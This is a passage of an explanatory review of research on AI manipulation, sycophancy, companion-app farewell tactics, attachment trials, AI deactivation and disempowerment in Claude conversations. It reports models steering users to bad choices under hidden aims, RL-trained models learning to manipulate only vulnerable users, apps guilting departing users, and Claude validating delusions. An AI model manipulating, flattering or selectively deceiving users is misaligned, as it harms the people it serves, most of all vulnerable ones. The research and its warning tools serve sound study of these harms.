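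Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade them. Another AI system counted the tactics, and it was right on 95 percent of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of difficult ones.

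Results also differed by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to commit money in the health and policy experiments, although their existing opinions hardened less often. Americans were more likely than Britons to donate. The researchers pooled all three experimental groups for these comparisons, including the people who only read cards, so the differences don't show that the model manipulates one nationality more easily than another. They are still a good reason not to assume that a British result holds in India.

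### Hidden aims and bad choices

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) decided in advance which choices were bad, whereas Akbulut and colleagues could not say whether switching funds was a mistake. They asked 233 people to imagine themselves in three situations, either as shoppers or as people with an emotional problem such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three bad ones. For a shopper looking for a fitness tracker, one bad option had a low initial price but a subscription that would eventually take her over budget.

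Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had the results of the participant's personality test. The researchers instructed one version to help the participant. Another had a hidden aim, which the researchers expressed as a score of 100 points for steering the participant to one bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and nothing for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

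In the shopping situations, people moved to a bad option about 60 percent of the time with either manipulative version. The paper gives two figures for the helpful version, 28 and 36 percent, but the gap is large either way. In the emotional situations, the rate was about 42 percent with the manipulative versions and 13 percent with the helpful one. The list of tactics made no clear difference. Like the DeepMind policy results, this suggests that a hidden aim is enough to produce the effect and that whoever sets it needs no expertise in psychology. An operator could set such an aim with a few lines of instructions that users never see.

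Few people seem to have noticed the assistant's hidden aim. Among shoppers, 87 percent found that assistant helpful, compared with 98 percent for the genuinely helpful one. Only 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. This rose to 29 percent when the assistant also had the list of tactics, so the tactics may have made the motive easier to spot.

These conditions were close to ideal for manipulation. The products had no brand names, participants knew nothing about them beyond the descriptions, and a bad choice cost them nothing. People spending their own money would probably choose more carefully. The emotional results also depend on the researchers' view of what is good for people. For instance, they counted venting to a friend as a bad option because research associates venting without reflection with worse mental health, but it may suit some people well.

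### Political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a short message the same model had written. Conversation itself may therefore explain some of the gap between chatbot and cards in the DeepMind study.

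Tailoring arguments to each person, a commonly feared method of AI persuasion, added only 0.43 points of persuasion in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They tried this in several ways, giving models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes also training them on details such as age and party. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies they tested, adding about 2.3 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

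The extra claims were less reliable. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 16 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, the models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The inaccuracies do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling one model to fabricate information increased its errors but not its persuasiveness.

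It is hard to say whether this counts as manipulation. Facts and evidence are proper ways to persuade, and a model that makes many claims and gets some wrong is more careless than deceptive. But few people could check 22 claims during a short conversation. If they are impressed by the number of claims without being able to judge them, the method bypasses their reasoning. It would presumably work best on people who know least about the subject, including those who have stopped learning about it because they can ask an AI.

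After a month, the longest follow-up in any of these experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the change from talking to GPT-4o remained. The researchers also made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, raising its effect from about 6 points to 9, by generating at least a dozen possible replies and using a second model to pick the most persuasive. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than expert human persuaders in written conversation.

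Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot unless they were paid. Their result on tailoring also applies only to chatbots given a handful of facts about a stranger. A companion or assistant with lasting memory might instead hold years of a user's confidences, and nobody has tested how persuasive those would make it.

### Flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice on personal conflicts, where there is often no correct answer. They first put thousands of requests for advice to 11 widely used models, which endorsed the user's actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the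 poster to be in the wrong. The models found the poster blameless in 51 percent of cases. The forum can misjudge, but it is unlikely to have been wrong about half of these posts.

In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat some people's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the others' as unreasonable and unjustified. People who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. Their willingness to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour was about half a point lower. In the other experiment, 804 people read about an imaginary conflict and a single reply from an AI, and the effects were larger, at about 2 points and 1.5 points.

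In the live experiment, people who used the flattering version rated its answers 9 percent higher than the other group rated theirs, trusted it 8 or 9 percent more depending on the kind of trust, and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. The two groups called their versions objective or fair about equally often. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version of this work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 people, in which flattery again made people less willing to repair their relationships.

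The weak point of the live experiment is that it compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat people's actions as "morally unacceptable", not with a neutral one. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and people may have wanted to return to the flattering chatbot partly because the critical one was unpleasant. A chatbot that asked how the other person saw the quarrel would have been a better comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, which may explain some of the effect on willingness to apologise.

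The word "dependence" in the title is also too strong. People who say after one conversation that they would use a service again are expressing satisfaction, as they might about a good dentist. The finding matters more for what it implies about companies' incentives. If users prefer flattery and mistake it for objectivity, a company that trains on their approval has a reason to supply it, and users' ratings of real conversations support the same conclusion. Flattery might still create dependence indirectly. Someone who leaves quarrels unrepaired may end up with fewer friends to consult, which in Emerson's terms increases the power of whoever remains. Cheng and colleagues did not follow people for long enough to test this.

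### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so most of them profit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when users try to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two of the researchers read the replies and classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or role-played holding the user back.

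The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, had none. These figures are better evidence about real products than an experiment in which researchers write the manipulative instructions, but they don't show why the apps behave as they do. Character.ai's users create the characters themselves, so a character may be possessive because its author wanted it to be. The tactics also reach only users who say goodbye, which people did in 12 to 23 percent of recorded conversations with three chatbots, one of them Flourish.

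De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When it answered with a plain goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When it answered "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it said that it existed solely for them and needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

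When a companion answered a goodbye by hinting that it had more to say, people stayed because they were curious. Others wrote back out of annoyance or politeness, and enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. The harm in any one of these exchanges is small, and a promise of one more thing naturally invites a reply, unlike a plain goodbye. The study shows that the tactics delay people's departure by a minute or so, but not that they bring people back the next day.

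The cruder tactics may drive customers away. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to abandon the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after the companion pleaded that it needed the user, and 74 after it pretended to grab the user's arm. The hint about one more thing held people longest but did not raise the rating, which averaged 43, so competition would do little to remove that tactic.

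### Strangers and regular users

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the hint worked better after a longer conversation. It was equally effective after 5 minutes and after 15. This is very little evidence about a companion someone has talked to every night for a year, and the researchers suggest that appeals to guilt in particular may need a closer relationship to work.

Dependent people may be easier to manipulate, because someone who has lost the relevant skill is less able to check the system's answers, and someone with no other source of advice or company has more to lose by refusing what it suggests. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to shift toward bad purchases. But regular users may be harder to manipulate, because they have had time to see the system make mistakes and learn how it tends to behave. Participants in an experiment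 may be unusually trusting, because they assume that a university would not give them a dishonest assistant.

Exploiting a dependent person may not require manipulation, since the shopkeeper knew exactly what she was paying. None of these experiments put anyone in her position, because participants could refuse the advice or close the window and lose almost nothing.

Researchers could not ethically make people dependent in order to exploit them, but they could recruit new and long-standing users of a companion app, randomly give users in each group plain or clingy farewells, and see which group stayed longer. The companies that run the apps could do this easily, since websites already routinely compare versions of a message this way.

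### Manipulation that nobody intended

In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the model to persuade, flatter or manipulate. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested flattered people without being told to. For other kinds of manipulation, the DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues provides a rough comparison. In addition to testing human participants, they had a language model play the participant in many policy conversations. Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5 percent of its replies when instructed to manipulate, in 22.3 percent when given only a hidden goal, and in 1.9 percent when its task was to help the person decide. A model with no goal of its own to promote may therefore manipulate people very little, at least in this setting.

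Training could give an AI system a goal that leads it to manipulate users, even if no one chose that goal. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train models to earn good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

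If vulnerable users reward manipulation, other users punish it, and their messages differ in a way the model can detect, training will tend to produce a model that treats the two groups differently. The model doesn't need anything like a plan for this to happen. It also doesn't need the patience of Oberman's adviser, as long as the manipulation earns a good rating immediately.

A company could easily miss a problem that affects only vulnerable users. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable and the company tests a model on 50 users chosen at random, there is a 36 percent chance that none of the 50 is vulnerable. Even if one is, a single bad conversation will barely change the average score. Dependence is also most likely to harm these vulnerable users.

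But the users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided how many would be vulnerable and what they would reward. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it. We don't know how many real users do, or how strongly. Companies also combine ratings with other signals that may discourage manipulation, although OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025 shows that these signals can fail to prevent sycophancy.

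### Warning people as it happens

If neither users nor companies can be counted on to notice manipulation, a separate program might point it out. Two teams tested this in 2026. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw labels on manipulative messages, which they could open to see the suspect words, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without warnings. An earlier version also had a panel listing every tactic so far, but testers found the panel overwhelming and mostly ignored it.

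The result is encouraging but incomplete. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so someone who reacted to the warnings by rejecting everything the chatbot said would have done very well. A useful warning must also leave people willing to take good advice, and testing that would require honest chatbots and some false alarms.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an assistant that sometimes flattered them, favoured particular brands or added things they had not asked for. People followed 71.7 percent of its slanted recommendations without warnings, and 53.7 percent when an animated dog briefly warned them at the moment of manipulation. Neither making people write a response to the warning nor teaching them about the tactics beforehand clearly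 helped. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate benefits.

The warnings worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one, and those who got warnings did not report noticing more. Flattery was the hardest to spot. Participants flagged it 4 percent of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77 percent of the time. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to comply. Recognising manipulation may not be enough to resist it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

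Neither team tested people who already depended on the assistant. Warnings would help these people less if their problem is a lack of alternatives, because a lonely user can believe that her AI companion's plea is a sales tactic and still have nobody else to talk to. The warnings also come from another AI system, which raises Bainbridge's question of who will notice when the alarm fails.

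## Long trials of attachment to AI and of giving it up

The experiments on manipulation were too short for people to grow attached to a chatbot. Since 2025, several teams have had volunteers talk to an AI system regularly for days or weeks, and these trials show how attachment begins. In 2026, a team led from Stanford University paid regular users to stop. This comes closer to testing dependence, because it shows what happens when people go without the AI they are used to.

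### A dial for warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They wanted to know whether a chatbot that behaves like a friend creates more attachment than one that behaves like a tool.

Kirk and colleagues adjusted a chatbot's friendliness by changing the model's internal workings instead of giving it hidden instructions, which users can undo by asking it to talk differently. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of calculation before it produces a word. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one businesslike, and used them to find an extra list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding this vector at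 one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes businesslike ones more likely. Adding half of it has a weaker effect, so friendliness can be adjusted by degrees.

The trial used five settings, from fully cold to fully warm, with the unmodified model in the middle. At the warm settings the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user. At the cold ones it was formal and impersonal. The settings also changed how sycophantic the model was. Its score on sycophancy tests was 37 percent at a setting slightly colder than any in the trial and 89 percent at one slightly warmer. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

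Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own lives or British policy, and to use a version of the chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and, about a month later, answered more questions.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can enjoy cigarettes less every year and still crave them as much as ever. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, people rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

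The table shows how many points higher the warm versions scored than the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100, either averaged over the month or measured at its end. Only the difference in helpfulness could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
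| Relied on it for problems or advice | +2.7 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About half of this change came from people growing to like the cold versions better, and ratings of the warm versions fell by only about 3 points. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Participants also felt less understood each week, whereas people in a deepening friendship would presumably feel better understood over time.

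Kirk and colleagues take this as an early sign of dependence, in which wanting grows as liking declines. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good, and people may feel a little sad when any pleasant, paid routine ends. The average answer was also slightly below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not quite agree that they were sad.

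Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye. About 44 percent stayed, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left (66 points compared with 36). The odds of staying were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month or a single conversation, and some people may have stayed only to be polite. Many also stayed to say goodbye to the coldest version, so the warm and cold groups did not differ clearly overall.

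Attachment was strongest when warmth was set to 0.5 on the dial, and full strength put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was at about 0.3 on the dial, so a company could get close to the maximum effect without building an extreme companion. People also preferred the warm versions from the first day, so building attachment did not reduce approval here, unlike in Oberman's model.

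The researchers also sorted participants by the direction of change in their liking and wanting. Both rose in 45 percent of people. In 23 percent, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person will fit this profile for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discusses personal matters and the cold one discusses policy. But by the same figures, about a fifth of people who talked to a cold version also fit the profile. Few of them can have been dependent on an impersonal chatbot after 20 short conversations, so calling the profile a signal of dependency seems too strong.

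### Loneliness and well-being

Attachment would matter less if it made people's lives better. After a month, Kirk and colleagues found no difference between the warm and cold groups in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but very small effects. Warm conversations improved mood immediately afterwards by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this boost shrank over the month.

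People who discussed their own problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. The policy group was somewhat better off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, and the personal group was about the same. This suggests that talking about personal problems did no direct harm but took time that could have gone to more beneficial conversations, although the comparison with the single-conversation group was not randomised.

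*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 people. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, how expressive its voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. None of this significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had. The trial did not control how much people used the chatbot, so this finding does not show that heavy use harms people. Lonely people may have used it more.

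Everyone in that trial had a chatbot, so it could not show whether having one made any difference. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a control, play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They found that Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But people who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had more influence on their dealings with family and friends. Four weeks after the trial, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, so people assigned to use the chatbot did not find it unusually hard to give up.

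Chatbots look less helpful when compared with a person. In the trial described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and students were in a better mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal. The researchers suspect that people also need a chance to give support. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have helped them, and that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. Afterwards, a third of the students who had texted another student exchanged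 contact details to stay in touch, while very few of those with the chatbot went on talking to Sam.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion apps do relieve loneliness, based on a series of studies that includes an analysis of users' reviews. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study of Replika users and a control group who started out about equally lonely. After one, three and five months, the Replika users were less lonely and less socially anxious than the control group, even though the control group had access to counselling. At five months, this study lasted longer than any of the other trials. It is unclear why it found a benefit and the Princeton trial by Guingrich and Graziano did not, but a companion may help some groups of people more than others.

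The longest study was observational. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to report more emotional isolation later, and isolated people tended to use chatbots more later. But the first result rests on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict disconnection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the possibility that chatbots worsen loneliness the more surprising and important part. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and cautioned against calling them a "spiral", since something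 else in people's lives could cause both changes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with other people.

Overall, using an AI companion for a few weeks doesn't seem to ease or worsen most volunteers' loneliness much. No trial has covered the people most likely to become dependent, those who seek out a companion and keep using it for years.

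### Advice from AI and from friends

By Emerson's account, a person depends less on a chatbot if she can easily turn to someone else. She could become more dependent even if her friends are as available as ever, because she might come to find them less worth asking.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this over three weeks with 1,364 Americans. One group discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views. A second group had a neutral version, a third had one that challenged them, and a fourth had no AI. The neutral version makes this a better test of flattery than the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which had no neutral version.

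People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering version than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering version were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people and their emotional well-being was no different. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this seemed to account for part of their lower satisfaction.

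These effects are small, and the weaker preference for friends appeared early in the trial and did not grow steadily. The researchers had also chosen topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship. The group without AI filled in surveys only at the start and end, not the weekly questions about social life, so we don't know whether the flattered group was less satisfied than it would have been with no chatbot.

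In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 55 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. Offering users a choice of personalities would probably not reduce flattery much.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found a similar shift in a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about relationships. People felt closer to the chatbot after each session and rated it more competent and useful. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people fell during the trial in two of the three groups. It did not fall in the third, whose chatbot had a profile of each user from a long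 questionnaire, perhaps because the profile made the chatbot seem more like a machine. But no group went without a chatbot, so the fall in the other two may have come from spending five days thinking about strained relationships.

People also act on AI's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent said they had followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* puts the figure at 60 percent for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, two weeks after the conversation. These participants relied on the AI, and they may have been right to, since good advice about a career need not make someone happier within two weeks.

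The trials also cast doubt on the importance of lasting memory. Dorri and Zwick argue that such memory gives companies power over users, and in Oberman's model it makes building reliance worthwhile. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbot forgot everything after each session, yet people felt better understood by it as the weeks passed. In the DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues found that people grew just as close to a chatbot that forgot earlier sessions as to one that remembered them. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had few effects, although people clearly noticed when the chatbot had it. Deleting what a system remembers therefore doesn't seem to prevent attachment, though memory may matter more after several years, since a few weeks of short conversations leave little to remember.

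### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these, 84 percent used it mostly for productivity, not for company. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

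Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. The difference was a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. The increase in time spent socialising was not statistically significant over the full two weeks, though the gap between the groups widened over time. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change detectably.

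Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues, where they would previously have asked an assistant. About 8 percent of the written answers mentioned turning to people like this, and 42 percent reported little or no change in social life. Loneliness fell more among people who had older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not fall more among those who used ChatGPT more each day. This may mean that AI gradually replaces contact with people as it becomes part of users' routines, or just that early adopters differ from other users.

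Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the other group. Its members also felt more competent and more autonomous, each by almost a fifth of a standard deviation, though neither difference had been significant when the fourteen days ended. Strangely, these two benefits appeared only after people could use AI again. They may have felt proud of having managed without it, or the result may be a fluke, since the researchers measured many things. The questionnaire measured how capable and how free to choose people felt, so it can't show whether they had recovered any skills or reasoned more independently.

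Participants who had gone without AI for fourteen days also said they were using it less than the other participants were. But ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use between the groups.

There are several reasons for caution about the fall in loneliness:

- Everyone knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight. People who expect screens to isolate them may have reported less loneliness for that reason, and all the social measures were self-reports.
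- The researchers paid $80 to people who kept off AI for two weeks and only $5.71 for one day. This probably explains why 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the fourteen-day group. If the less lonely people in the one-day group were more likely to leave, those who remained would make giving up AI look better than it was.
- Only about 70 percent of the original participants answered the later survey, so the results on competence and autonomy are less secure than the main ones.

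Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for measured differences between participants who stayed and those who left before the final survey, but they could not adjust for unmeasured differences. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis, and it presumably did not want this result. The increase in social contact seems plausible, but such a small effect on loneliness needs to be replicated.

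### What taking AI away can show

When researchers give people a new chatbot, they can watch an attachment form, but they can't see what years of AI use have already displaced. A person who has asked ChatGPT for recipes since 2023 may not notice that she has stopped ringing her sister for them. Taking the assistant away can reveal such changes. It will also become more practical than introducing a new one, because few people who have never used AI will be left to recruit.

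Giving up AI does not simply reverse the effects of starting to use it, so the two-week trial mainly detects losses that people can undo quickly. Two weeks is long enough to start asking colleagues for help again but may be too short to relearn a skill. If the shopkeeper gave up her assistant for two weeks, she might enjoy talking to other shopkeepers and still be unable to prepare her tax return.

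The trial also provides some evidence on how people cope without AI. Fewer people dropped out of the group asked to give it up for fourteen days than out of the one-day group, and 81 percent of those who completed the final survey had fully complied. Their mood and working hours held steady. These results count against the strongest claims about individual dependence, that ordinary users already can't function without their assistants. If they couldn't, many would have cheated or left, and the rest would have felt worse or worked longer hours to keep up.

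This evidence counts less against more modest claims. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who found the idea unbearable, or whose job required AI, had reason not to join. They measured how long people worked but not how much they got done or how well. Participants also knew when the fortnight would end, unlike someone who permanently loses an AI companion without warning, and they could put off the tasks they found hardest.

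The trial provides very little evidence about institutions. While one employee goes without AI, her colleagues still have it, and so do her bank, her doctor and the companies that supply her employer. A company can usually manage if one person works slowly for two weeks, but it might not if every employee lost the assistant on the same day, particularly if it had already dismissed the people who used to do the work. In the earlier example of the hospital group, a pharmacist could avoid AI for two weeks while the drug orders still ran through it. To test the hospitals, researchers would have to choose some at random and switch off their AI systems, and the hospitals that depended on AI most would be the least likely to volunteer.

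## Records of real use: conversations, clinics and outages

The trials of attachment to AI and of going without it included only volunteers. Records of ordinary use also cover people who would never join a trial, such as someone who consults a chatbot during a breakdown. But nobody randomly assigned these people to use AI or lose access to it, so it is harder to tell what the AI caused.

### The forest example

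In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They were looking for situational disempowerment, and they explain it with the example of a person deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a local forest. An AI assistant could disempower her in three ways:

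- It could lead her to believe that the area is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. The study calls this reality distortion.
- She might know the facts, but the assistant could press her into the view that economic needs should come first, against her own values. This is value judgement distortion.
- She might know the facts and keep her values, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write her public comment on the project. If the comment fails to express her position, that is action distortion.

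The shopkeeper is situationally disempowered when she files a wrong tax return that she believes is right. Losing a skill, such as forgetting the tax categories, does not count by itself.

A transcript seldom shows a person's values or what she did next, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. Doctors could disempower their patients, because they control prescriptions and explain the illness, but they do not when they act in their patients' interest. The study counts potential when an assistant confirms a doubtful belief, or when a user keeps asking it who is right and what to do. It counts actual disempowerment only when the transcript contains some sign of it, such as a user saying that she acted on a false belief or regrets sending a message the assistant wrote.

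### What one conversation in a thousand means

Severe potential was rare. Each of the three forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and reality distortion was the most common. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, meaning that the user was in acute crisis or danger. To show the scale, Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. A rate of exactly one in a thousand would then mean 100,000 conversations daily. The rates they measured give these figures:

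| Finding | Share of conversations | Number per day, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe vulnerability | about 0.3% | about 300,000 |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |

These figures count conversations, not people, and the risk varies by topic. If it were the same in every conversation, someone who had three a day would have roughly one with severe potential for reality distortion each year. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some form, as did about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent in software development, which made up around 40 percent of all use. Someone going through a divorce may therefore have such a conversation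 every evening, even though a programmer may never have one.

In the conversations with potential for reality distortion, Claude emphatically agreed with what users already suspected, for example that relatives and government agencies were watching them, more often than it made things up, which was rare. Users then built on the confirmation, and in most cases the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In other conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote out romantic messages in full and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for these judgements and scripts, and seldom argued with them.

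Some people in the study went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators after Claude had validated their theories, and most of them still believed the theories when the conversation ended. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These people were plainly worse off, but it is hard to say how much of the harm Claude caused. Someone already convinced that he was under surveillance might have confronted his neighbours anyway. Nobody obviously gains when a chatbot confirms a delusion, so these records don't show exploitation either.

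The study also analysed 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe signs of dependence. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. In roughly a quarter of these conversations, the user had no working support from other people, and in most of the rest that support had gaps. Emerson's theory would predict this, though isolation could be either a cause or a result of the dependence.

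### Can the numbers be trusted?

A conversation record shows one episode in a person's life. If she regrets a decision a week later and tells her sister instead of Claude, the regret does not appear in the data. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual disempowerment are probably underestimates. They detected no actual value judgement distortion in the 1.5 million conversations, but people can take years to notice that they have been living by someone else's values.

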